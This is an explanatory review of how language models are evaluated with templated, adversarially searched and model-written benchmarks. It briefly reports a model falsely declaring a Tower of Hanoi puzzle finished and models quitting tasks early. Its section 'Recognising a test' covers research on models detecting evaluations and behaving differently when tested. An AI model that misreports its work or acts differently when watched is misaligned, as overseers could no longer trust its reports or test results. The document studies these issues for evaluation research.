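Zhou and colleagues held the density at 0.5, so the premises state the relation for about half of all pairs. The easiest level is an exception because its three events need at least two premises. A sparser puzzle offers fewer routes to an answer, while a denser one leaves little to infer. With density fixed, a drop in accuracy can't come from a change in the share of relations the model has to work out.

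The number of premises rises from 2 to 60, so the hardest puzzles are also much longer. The average weight hardly changes across the six levels, so they differ almost entirely in the number of events and whatever grows with it. Accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose, with an average correlation of −0.96 across eight models. This shows that bigger puzzles are harder, but it isn't evidence that the weights are right.

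The score also leaves out how many steps an answer requires. At the top level, if the relation between two events is unstated, premises link both events to the same three or four other events on average. Sometimes two premises are enough to answer the question, as with the long CLEVR questions that had short effective versions. In those cases, the model may have more premises to search through without needing a longer chain of reasoning.

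Yes/no answers are easy to guess, so Zhou and colleagues also required each model to list its steps, and a program checked each step against the premises. They counted a response as true reasoning only if the answer and all the steps were correct. By this measure, GPT-5-mini fell from 93.5% at the easiest level to 72.5% at the hardest, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.5% at the hardest.

DeepSeek-R1's result is mostly due to the output limit. Zhou and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and 74 of the model's 200 answers at the top level ran past that. Of the 126 it finished, 125 were right, though 4 of those included a faulty step. The finished questions were probably the easier ones, but the score doesn't show the point where DeepSeek-R1 could no longer reason about time.

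Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not have this problem with the limit. Its true-reasoning score at the top level was 75.5%, but another 22% of its responses had the right answer with at least one step marked wrong, so 97.5% of its final answers were correct. Some of those steps may have been valid, because the checker accepts a step only if it is as precise as all the premises together allow. For example, if two premises imply that A is before B or meets it, and a third rules out "meets", a model that writes "before or meets" has reasoned correctly from the first two but fails the check. More premises create more chances for this, so the marking can get stricter as the puzzles grow.

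### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about a falling curve began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used four puzzles of adjustable size, and a program checked every move. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

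Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. Near that point, the models also began writing less reasoning, even though they mostly had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people. The original study included such puzzles and counted every response to them as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition. With $N$ pairs and a boat for $k$ people, a solution exists only if $k \geq 4$ or $N \leq 2k-1$.

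The points for unsolvable puzzles have to be removed from the curve, but they didn't cause the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. It usually made its first mistake within about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the model had therefore seen few of them in training.

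The other main objection concerns the length of the answer. Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk doubles the list a model has to write. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. The last two columns below show how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got 99.9% or 99% of single moves right:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
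| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

A 64,000-token limit leaves room for the moves for 12 disks but not 13. Most models collapsed before nine disks, so the limit itself can't be the reason. Lawsen, who had to correct an earlier version of this calculation, argues that models stop early on their own. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

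Some failures were certainly not caused by output limits. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model, run without extended reasoning. The model made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It continued for 40 more steps with invalid moves, then reported the puzzle finished at move 63, although the solution takes 127. The attempt used only a few hundred tokens, far below any output limit.

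Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently became less reliable per move as the puzzle grew. A small, constant error rate would also produce a steep drop, as the table shows, but it doesn't fit Claude's results. With ten disks, Claude made its first error at around move 100, which suggests that it got roughly 99% of moves right. At that rate it should have solved 73% of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 disks, it went wrong before move 50. This pattern supports Shojaee and colleagues' view that accumulated errors alone don't explain the collapse.

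Lawsen also ran a small test with a different kind of answer, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for firm figures, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could easily have memorized. But the result is consistent with a finding from the original study, where putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Both results suggest that the models knew how to solve the puzzle but couldn't carry out hundreds of moves in text, which is a much narrower weakness than being unable to plan.

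The number of moves is also a poor way to compare difficulty across puzzles. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but hardly any decisions. The prompt for the block-stacking puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which is far harder to find than any working solution, but the checking program accepted any solution that worked.

### Searching the slot values

A difficulty setting only reveals weaknesses that its designer thought of. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the template fixed and searches for slot values that make a model fail. In one of the GSM-Symbolic templates it uses, the model must calculate how long somebody will take to peel and sauté a given number of shrimps. The numerical slots are the peeling speed, the batch size, the cooking time and the total number of shrimps, which must be divisible by both the speed and the batch size. There are 2,096 valid sets of numbers,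 even before counting different names and foods. A random sample of 50 could easily miss the few that make a model fail.

Trying every combination would be slow, so the search needs a clue about which ones are promising. Mondorf and colleagues collect 200 correct responses to the same template and record the average internal state of the model during each. For a new response with average state $h$, they compute

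$$d = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the correct responses and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A large $d$ means that the model is in an unusual state for this problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, a wrong answer had a larger $d$ than a right one in 80% of comparisons.

The search starts from one instance and changes one slot at a time. It ranks the new instances with a version of $d$ that takes less compute and needs only the question, runs the model on 16 of them, and keeps the 16 with the largest $d$ found so far. It also tries some instances at random to avoid getting stuck. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the kept instances was 0% for the median template.

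Across all the instances the search tried, Llama-3.2-3B scored 17.6% lower than on the original problems, compared with 9.7% lower on random instances. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. So even a model that looks robust on random instances can fail on many others. All the models date from 2024, and the method doesn't by itself explain why they failed. The steps of each problem stay the same, but the arithmetic may vary in difficulty, and many of the milder failures were arithmetic errors.

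### Certifying hard templates

QuickScope searches for whole templates with high failure rates, but a template tested only a few times can show a high failure rate by chance. Lundy and colleagues had a budget of 20,000 model calls, and spreading them evenly over DyVal's 4,440 templates would give each only four or five. If a model fails a template's questions half the time, it has a 6% chance of failing four out of four. Among a thousand such templates, the model would fail all four questions on about 60.

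QuickScope therefore concentrates its calls where they are most useful. It adapts an existing algorithm called COUP:

1. Start with 50 random templates, run the model on fresh instances of them, and calculate a lower and an upper bound for each template's failure rate.
2. In every batch of 20 calls, spend half on the template with the highest failure rate so far.
3. Spend the rest on templates with the highest upper bounds, since these might turn out to be even harder.
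4. Now and then, add a new template. Choose half of these at random and the others with a model that predicts failure rates from the templates' settings.
5. When a template's lower bound reaches a threshold, such as 90%, certify it as hard and stop testing it.

The calls in a batch run at the same time, so the program has to choose them all before it has any results. While planning, it treats each chosen call as if it had returned the template's lower bound. This lowers the upper bound of a template that already has calls waiting, so the next call tends to go to a different template.

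If $\theta_i$ is the true failure rate of template $i$ and $L_i$ is its lower bound, the guarantee is

$$P(L_i \leq \theta_i \text{ for every } i) \geq 1-\delta$$

with $\delta = 0.01$. In other words, there is at least a 99% chance that every template certified at 90% really does have a failure rate of 90% or more. For a single template tested once, 44 failures in a row would be enough for that level of confidence, because $0.9^{44}$ is just under 1%. QuickScope needs stronger evidence, since it tests many templates and checks the bounds again and again. (The guarantee applies to the exact algorithm. To save time, Lundy and colleagues update all the bounds only when the pool of templates has grown by half.)

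They tried it on GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning switched off. The five hardest DyVal templates were all arithmetic, with a depth of 9 or 10. On new instances, the ten hardest templates had an average failure rate above 99%, and the rates for all of the top hundred fell within the original bounds. Timeouts and answers the program couldn't read counted as correct, so formatting problems didn't inflate the failure rates.

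It is unsurprising that a small model without reasoning fails at very deep arithmetic. Lundy and colleagues got a more interesting result by dividing the failure rate by the logarithm of the graph's approximate size, so that failures on simple questions counted for more. Of the top hundred templates by this measure, 89 had a depth of only 2 or 3, and just six had also been in the first top hundred. The top ten still had an average failure rate of 91%. Length can hardly explain failures on such shallow graphs, so these templates are a much better place to look for a specific weakness.

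A search can also keep finding the same weakness. In Lundy and colleagues' search, all 81 templates certified at a threshold of 80% were arithmetic. When they penalized templates that resembled ones already certified, the number certified fell to 46, but six of those involved linear equations.

### What a searched failure rate means

Suppose a model fails on 2% of the 2,096 sets of numbers in the shrimp problem, or about 42 sets. If a search finds 16 of these and makes a test from them, the model scores zero on that test, although it would answer correctly 98% of the time on sets picked at random. Because the search selected questions the model fails on, the test's failure rate mainly measures how well the search worked.

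Testing on fresh instances, as Lundy and colleagues did, solves only part of this problem. It removes templates that looked hard only by chance, but the certified templates are still the worst of thousands. A 90% failure rate on depth-10 arithmetic also does not show how often people ask such questions.

Comparing models is risky too. Mondorf and colleagues ran a separate search for each model, so each model faced different questions. A larger drop could mean that the model is more fragile or that the search happened to work better on it. The simplest remedy is to also report results on a random sample, as they did, though that sample represents only the values the designer allowed.

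Ordinary filtering has a similar effect. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) built a set of games in which a model has to ask questions to uncover a hidden answer. They removed games that their trial models won over 90% or under 10% of the time. This helps separate models, as intended. But the best model's 74% success rate depends partly on which games they removed, so it doesn't measure the share of all such games that the model can win.

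### Twelve templates for tool-using agents

Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) generates tests for agents from twelve templates. Each template describes a procedure and targets one main kind of failure. A single setting lengthens the procedure over five levels.

| What the agent has to do | Setting, level 1 to level 5 | Main failure |
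|---|---|---|
| Call a tool repeatedly until a total reaches a target | Target: 10 to 200 | Going on too long, or adding wrongly |
| Choose between two tools after each result | Choices: 2 to 9 | Choosing the wrong tool |
| Send odd and even items of a list to different tools, then combine the results | Items: 3 to 7 | Taking shortcuts, or combining wrongly |
| Apply the same tool to every item | Items: 3 to 7 | Skipping or repeating items |
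| Give some items an extra step, depending on a result | Items: 3 to 7 | Missing an item that qualifies, or processing one that doesn't |
| Run a loop inside another loop | Outer rounds: 2 to 6 | Grouping calls too early, or losing results |
| Ask a tool how many rounds to run, then choose a tool in each | Difficulty number: 1 to 5 | Losing track over many rounds |
| Explore a branching tree level by level | Depth: 2 to 6 | Miscounting the depth, or revisiting places |
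| Process all items, give some an extra step, then combine | Items: 3 to 7 | Confusing the selection with the combining |
| Choose between tools inside a double loop | Outer rounds: 2 to 6 | Confusing the choices with the loops |
| Run several calls for each item of a list | Items: 3 to 7, calls each: 2 to 4 | Dropping the repeated calls for some items |
| Explore a tree repeatedly until a total reaches a target | Target: 10 to 200 | Confusing the stopping rule with the exploring |

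The tools are simple functions on whole numbers, and they have names like "tool_a" so the model can't guess what to do from the names. Elkoussy and Perez also avoided the problem with output limits. They dropped tasks that take more than 50 calls and allowed ten calls plus ten more for each level, which is enough for a correct run at every level.

To find out what went wrong in a run, Elkoussy and Perez compare the agent's record of calls with rules that a program derives from a correct run. They need this comparison because a wrong answer on the double loop doesn't prove that the agent grouped its calls too early. The rules cover the choice of tool, the inputs, and the order and number of calls. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the agent followed, with rules about order and number weighted most heavily.

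All seven models did worst at following the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed it 15% of the time, yet 94% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.87 against 0.74), but only 43% of its answers were correct.

DeepSeek's result probably isn't a weakness in these particular tasks. The tools only calculate, so the order of calls matters only when one call depends on the result of another, and Elkoussy and Perez note that models often run calls in parallel that the procedure lists in sequence. The same behavior could be serious in their example of a medical agent that has to check for dangerous drug interactions before it recommends a treatment.

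Each model did 30 runs per template, but on only ten different tasks, so the results for single templates rest on little data. That is still enough to reveal a total failure. For example, Elkoussy and Perez trained a small Qwen model on simpler versions of these procedures. The model's overall accuracy rose from 13% to 57%, but it got no answers right when the task required choosing between tools inside a double loop.

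## How templates compare with questions written by people and by language models

A search over templates finds only failures on questions that the templates can produce. To find other failures, evaluators need questions from people or from a language model. The table compares these sources with templates.

| Who or what writes the questions | Who sets the type balance | Is the answer certain? | Labels on each item | Weaknesses it reveals best | Weaknesses it tends to miss |
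|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that fills templates | The designer | Yes, if the program is right | Template, slot values, often the solution steps | Those the designer suspected | Trouble with other wordings |
| Paid workers reading a passage | The workers' habits | Mostly | Passage and answer | Common reading errors | Those that word matching hides |
| Users of a search engine | The users | Often not | Few | Those that users run into often | Those on rare question types |
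| People trying to defeat a model | That model's weaknesses | After other people check it | The model's wrong answer | Those nobody predicted | Those the defeated model didn't have |
| Experts | The exam's authors | Usually | Subject | Gaps in advanced knowledge | Failures of one particular step |
| A language model reading a document | The model's habits, unless the designer sets categories | Usually, but two checks found 8% and 15% faulty | Source passage, requested categories | Gaps in knowledge of chosen documents | Those that only harder questions expose |

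### Questions from people

For SQuAD (2016), online workers read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions whose answers were stretches of that paragraph. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, point out that such workers earn more per hour if they work fast, so some reuse patterns. A human-written test can therefore contain something like templates, but without a record of which questions share one.

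Earlier research that Gill and colleagues cite found that a model can often answer SQuAD questions by picking a phrase of the right kind near the question's key words. For example, it can answer when a battle took place by picking the date closest to the battle's name. This shortcut requires the passage, so the very low score on SQuAD when a model sees only the question doesn't rule it out.

Natural Questions (2019) consists of questions that people typed into Google. Annotators looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page, which didn't always have one. The people asking hadn't read the page, so they couldn't borrow its wording. The mix of question types matches search traffic, which helps an evaluator estimate how often a weakness will matter in search but leaves few examples of rare types.

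In *LiveRAG*, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the questions in different datasets are. They replaced each word with its part of speech and compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. Natural Questions shrank to about a fifth of its size, while PopQA, which fills templates with facts from a database, shrank to less than a tenth. PopQA's questions were also far more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.02 for Natural Questions. This uniformity is useful when an evaluator wants two questions to differ only in a name, but it means PopQA will reveal little of a model's trouble with unusual phrasing.

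Adversarial NLI (2019) uses the same inference task as HANS. People received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a second sentence to fit that label, trying to make a model choose the wrong label. Other people checked the labels, and later rounds used stronger models. Dynabench (2021) provided a web platform for using this method on several tasks. Writers don't need a hypothesis about the model's weakness, since they can keep trying until something works. But the model they are trying to fool largely determines how many questions of each type the set contains. If it handles negation well, the set will contain few negation questions, and a later model that fails at negation may lose very few points.

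Experts who write examinations usually balance the questions by subject. A label such as "chemistry" doesn't show whether a model lacked a fact or made a mistake several steps into the solution. Experts' time is also expensive, so some categories may get very few questions, as in FrontierMath.

### Tests written from documents

A language model can turn a document into a test within minutes. In *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025), several models receive a passage and a summary of the whole document, and write questions, answers and supporting quotations. A program discards questions whose quotations don't closely match the passage. It then groups near-identical questions, keeps one from each group and weights it in proportion to the group's size. If every model writes a question about when a treaty was signed, that question counts several times, so the kinds of questions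 models tend to write partly determine what the test emphasizes.

Twenty annotators checked about 2,000 of the questions and found roughly 85% to be clear and answerable from the passage. The figure was 96% for questions written by o3-mini, but these covered a narrow range of topics.

Shashidhar and colleagues also used the method to recreate seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, from a few Wikipedia pages each, at a total cost of less than $15. The models' average scores ranked in the same order on the new questions as on the originals, a rank correlation of 1, but this is based on only seven averages. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30.

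The second number matters more for finding weaknesses, because a test can rank models correctly overall and still be wrong about which subject a model is bad at. Some of the mismatch may only reflect changes in difficulty, though. If the new astronomy questions are harder than the old ones and the new anatomy questions are easier, the pooled correlation falls even if the new questions still rank the models correctly within each subject.

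In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) compared human-written questions from twelve datasets with questions written by language models. They took 100 passages from each dataset. For each passage, a model listed topics and wrote one question per topic, with the answer and an explanation. They then tested 13 models on both sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions pooled from five generating models, the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.91 and the correlation between accuracies was 0.74.

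The rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With 13 models, 0.91 means that the squared differences add up to 34, so a typical model moved by about 1.6 places. For open-ended questions, the rank correlation was only 0.61, which corresponds to 3.3 places. The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions:

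| Question writer | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Accuracy correlation, open-ended | Rank correlation, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models together | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

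GPT-4.1-mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model got them right. More generally, models tended to do better on longer questions, probably because the extra detail gives clues to the answer.

Many of the human-written questions in this comparison made no sense without their passage, so Llama-4-Maverick rewrote them and added wrong answers to choose from. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question that named Super Bowl 50, its stadium and its city. The results were nearly the same when two other models did the rewriting, which suggests that Llama-4-Maverick's own multiple-choice questions did not match the rewritten ones best just because it had rewritten them.

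Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from textbooks in six subjects and checked 120 of them by hand. They found 111 (92.5%) completely correct, with a 95% Wilson interval from 86% to 96%. One faulty question asked whether "the text" mentioned that a protective film on metal could heal itself, without supplying the text. If 7.5% of the answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 92.5%, and the test can't reliably separate the best models. Faults that cluster in one question type are worse, because the low score on that type will look like a weakness of the model.

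### Valid but easier

To test whether a model could recreate tests of a particular ability, Gill and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of CondaQA, which tests negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. In CondaQA, people wrote each question and then made three edited versions of its passage, one rewording the negation, one changing what it applies to and one removing it. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the fire destroys the guitar too, which changes the answer to whether he could still use it. The edits create contrasts like those in HANS or BBQ, but in ordinary prose and with a label for each kind of edit.

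The edited version of DROP has no such labels. One of the researchers tried to add them by hand and couldn't reliably recognise one of the three kinds of edit. A template generator could have recorded the kind of each edit without extra work.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote few valid questions when given the instructions that had worked for human writers. Prompts written from scratch did little better at first, with 37.5% of questions valid for CondaQA and 25% for DROP. Gill and colleagues then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first one that passed a series of automatic checks. After several rounds of changes, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. A list of reasoning types, which had helped with DROP, made the CondaQA questions much worse.

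Sixteen language-processing researchers then judged new and original questions without knowing which were which. They accepted 64.5% of the new CondaQA questions and 58.1% of the originals, a difference of two questions out of 31. The new questions therefore followed the guidelines about as well as the human-written ones.

The new versions were also easier. The table gives scores on the originals, then on the new versions. In the "whole group" column, a CondaQA question counts only if the model answers it correctly for all four versions of the passage. The DROP column measures word overlap with the correct answer.

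| Model | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, whole group | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

GPT-4o ranked last on the original CondaQA questions, with about 30% wrong, but first on the generated questions, with about 16% wrong. A developer who used only the generated questions would have missed much of GPT-4o's trouble with negation.

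Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that generated questions are easier. The CondaQA percentages are consistent with a set of 116 original questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points, so the order of models with similar scores is mostly chance. On DROP, all five models ranked the same on both sets of questions, though they scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated ones.

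It is also unclear why the new questions were easier. The human-written CondaQA questions are longer, and Gill and colleagues suspect that step-by-step prompts made the generated ones simpler. Selection may also have contributed, because they kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer. This removes confusing questions, and probably some valid but difficult ones too.

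Model-written questions aren't always easier than human-written ones. The recreated MMLU questions were harder than the originals, although faulty questions could account for some of the difference.

### Choosing the categories first

If a designer asks a model for questions about a document without specifying what kinds, the kinds depend on the model. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes DataMorgana, a tool that lets the designer choose the kinds of question. The tool generates tests for systems that look up documents before answering.

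The designer describes several sets of categories in ordinary language and gives each category a probability. One set might divide questions into those that ask for a fact and those that invite a longer explanation, and another might divide users into patients and doctors. For each new question, the program picks a random document and one category from every set, then asks a model for a question that fits them all. Since it picks from each set independently, the expected share of a combination is

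$$P(c_1,\dots,c_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i(c_i)$$

where $p_i(c_i)$ is the probability of category $c_i$ in set $i$. If 20% of the questions are comparisons and 10% come from patients, about 2% will be comparisons from patients.

Filice and colleagues tried this on medical papers about viruses. Without categories, the model wrote long questions with several parts, such as one about the main routes of coronavirus transmission in Wuhan and which mattered more. When they asked for short, natural questions from a clinical researcher, it wrote "When do RSV infections peak in children?", which is much closer to the questions experts had written about the same papers.

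The extra control has a drawback, because not every document suits every category. A language model judged that the document contained the answer to 89% of DataMorgana's questions about the medical papers, compared with 98% of questions generated without category restrictions. For the documents behind a government chatbot for citizens, the figures were 82% and 96%.

Carmel and colleagues used DataMorgana to write LiveRAG, a set of 895 questions. They defined eight sets of categories, including the type of answer, politeness, spelling mistakes and the user's expertise. Each question's category is picked independently from each set, as in a randomised experiment. Questions with severe spelling mistakes should therefore contain about the same mixture of answer types as correctly spelled ones, so an evaluator can compare the two groups directly. But the eight sets allow 8,064 combinations, nine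 times the number of questions, so the test can't show whether, for example, spelling mistakes matter more in comparison questions from novices.

A category label in such a test is also less reliable than a label from a template. A counting label in CLEVR is reliable because the generator ran a counting function to answer the question. DataMorgana's label records only the kind of question the model was asked to write, so a question labelled "expert" may be one that any novice could ask.

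LiveRAG's results by category are also hard to use because they rely on an estimated difficulty score for each question, and Carmel and colleagues are inconsistent about whether high scores mean hard or easy questions. Most of the differences between categories were not statistically significant anyway.

Quotas are a stricter alternative to probabilities. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models write tests with set numbers of questions for each topic, format and level of difficulty. After every batch, a program counts the missing questions and requests them. Later checks removed faulty questions, leaving 14,893 of 16,669. If those checks reject more questions of one type than another, they change the balance, so a designer should recount after them.

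Among the six models that wrote questions in every subject, the share of questions rejected ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5-mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. Zheng and colleagues found that models with more rejected questions also wrote tests that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). This is weak evidence because it comes from only six models, and without GPT-5-mini the correlation would be about −0.15.

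### Do templated benchmarks wear out sooner?

A benchmark saturates when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart. Templates might speed this up, because developers and models can learn their patterns. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such an effect in 60 text benchmarks. They measured saturation as

$$S = e^{-R^2} \qquad\text{with}\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}$$

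where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of their difference. A value near 1 means that the gap between them is small compared with the noise. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks scored 0.7 or more.

The 14 templated benchmarks and the 46 others did not differ significantly in saturation (p = 0.10). Templates also had no reliable effect in an analysis that accounted for age, size and other features.

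So few benchmarks can't rule out much. Suppose that about half of each group is saturated. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{14}+\frac{0.25}{46}} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 30 points either way. Even if templated benchmarks really saturated 30 points more often than others, a study of this size would miss the effect about half the time. In a comparison of shares, a p-value of 0.10 would correspond to an observed difference of about 25 points, which is hardly a sign that the groups are alike.

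The study's "templated" group also differs from the template-based tests that researchers use to diagnose weaknesses. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as templated if its prompts repeat a structure such as "What is the capital of...?", whether or not a program computed the answers. CLEVR, HANS, BBQ and GSM-Symbolic aren't among the 60 benchmarks in the study.

Who wrote the questions may matter more than whether they follow a template. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were the most saturated but also older, and fully synthetic ones showed little saturation but were recent. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests.

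### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a prompt as a test may behave differently than it would with a user. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists four kinds of clue: rigid formatting such as multiple choice, artificial details such as invented websites, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about why anyone would ask such a thing. Template-made prompts often contain the first two. According to the paper, larger models rely less on format and more on context. If so, more natural wording won't do much to stop the largest models from recognising a test, because few users would ask, for example, for the colour of a cube to the left of a sphere.

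It is difficult to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, because benchmark questions and real chats differ in many ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment by Devbunova on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. Probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chats had mainly learned to detect the format of the prompt. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context found a genuine signal that the model distinguished tests from real use.

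The choice of real conversations also matters. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a tool to measure how easily models recognise a given benchmark as a test. They found that 11.25% of the variance in their measurements depended on which model had written the replies in the real conversations, which was enough to change the ranking of the models they studied.

To find out whether templates in particular help a model recognize a test, researchers would have to compare template-made and hand-written questions about the same task. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) comes close by giving one model, GPT-OSS-20B, prompts in both test-like and everyday wording. But the test-like prompts also ask the model to show its work, while the everyday ones ask only for the answer. Asking a model to show its work can change its accuracy whether or not it suspects a test.

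## 2024 to 2026: the mixture of questions and the diagnosis of skills

However the questions are written, someone has to decide how many of each kind a test contains. That decision reversed the ranking of two systems in TDIUC, and it can do the same to language models. Suppose one model scores 80% on science questions and 60% on questions about art and sports, while another scores 74% and 68%. The first model is ahead only if science makes up more than 57% of the test. The mixture also determines whether anyone can find the cause of a failure. If every question requires two skills, a low score can't show which of them is missing.

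### How often the order changes

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 existing benchmarks. A small language model labels each question by subject, by skill (knowledge, reasoning or values) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. The labels show large differences between tests with similar names or purposes. More than half of the questions in MMLU are about the humanities and social sciences, but 76% of those in its Korean counterpart are about science and technology. A model that does worse on the Korean test may therefore be weak in science rather than in Korean.

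To see whether such differences affect rankings, the researchers tested 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) change order between science questions and questions about art and sports. Some swaps may be due to chance, because a few wrong answers can reverse the order of two nearly equal models.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Among pairs of models whose overall scores were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the median gap within subjects was 4.70 points. The gap within subjects is the absolute difference in each subject, averaged across subjects for each pair. It is usually larger than the overall gap because leads in opposite directions don't cancel. For example, a model that leads by 6 points in one subject and trails by 4 in another of equal size has an overall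 lead of 1 point but an average gap of 5. Chance also inflates absolute differences, but with about 5,500 questions per broad subject, it probably accounts for only about one of the 4.70 points.

The researchers then drew 100 tests of 1,000 questions from the collection for each of four mixtures. One mixture was random, one was stratified by subject, and two copied the subjects of existing tests. A model's average score varied by 3.4 points between mixtures in English and by 5.0 in Korean. The overall ranking stayed mostly the same, but neighbouring models often swapped places.

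A developer choosing a model for one purpose may care more about these local changes than about the whole ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* uses the example of a legal chatbot, comparing a general mixture of questions with one made of legal questions that require reasoning and a written answer. Qwen3-Next-80B came first on the general mixture, but the smaller Qwen3-30B came first on the legal one.

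### From third place to eighth

A model's ranking can change a lot even when the model performs just as well as before. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge how urgently somebody needs medical care, with four possible answers ranging from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The cases come from five sources, including patients' posts on Reddit. When the researchers left out the Reddit posts, GPT-5-mini fell from third to eighth of twelve models.

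The published scores by source show why. Here are the six models that finished third to eighth without the Reddit posts, in their original order, with their accuracy in per cent on the cases that had a single clear answer:

| Model | All 527 cases | 180 Reddit posts | 347 other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2 | 70.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8 | 68.9 | 81.0 |
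| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8 | 53.9 | 79.5 |

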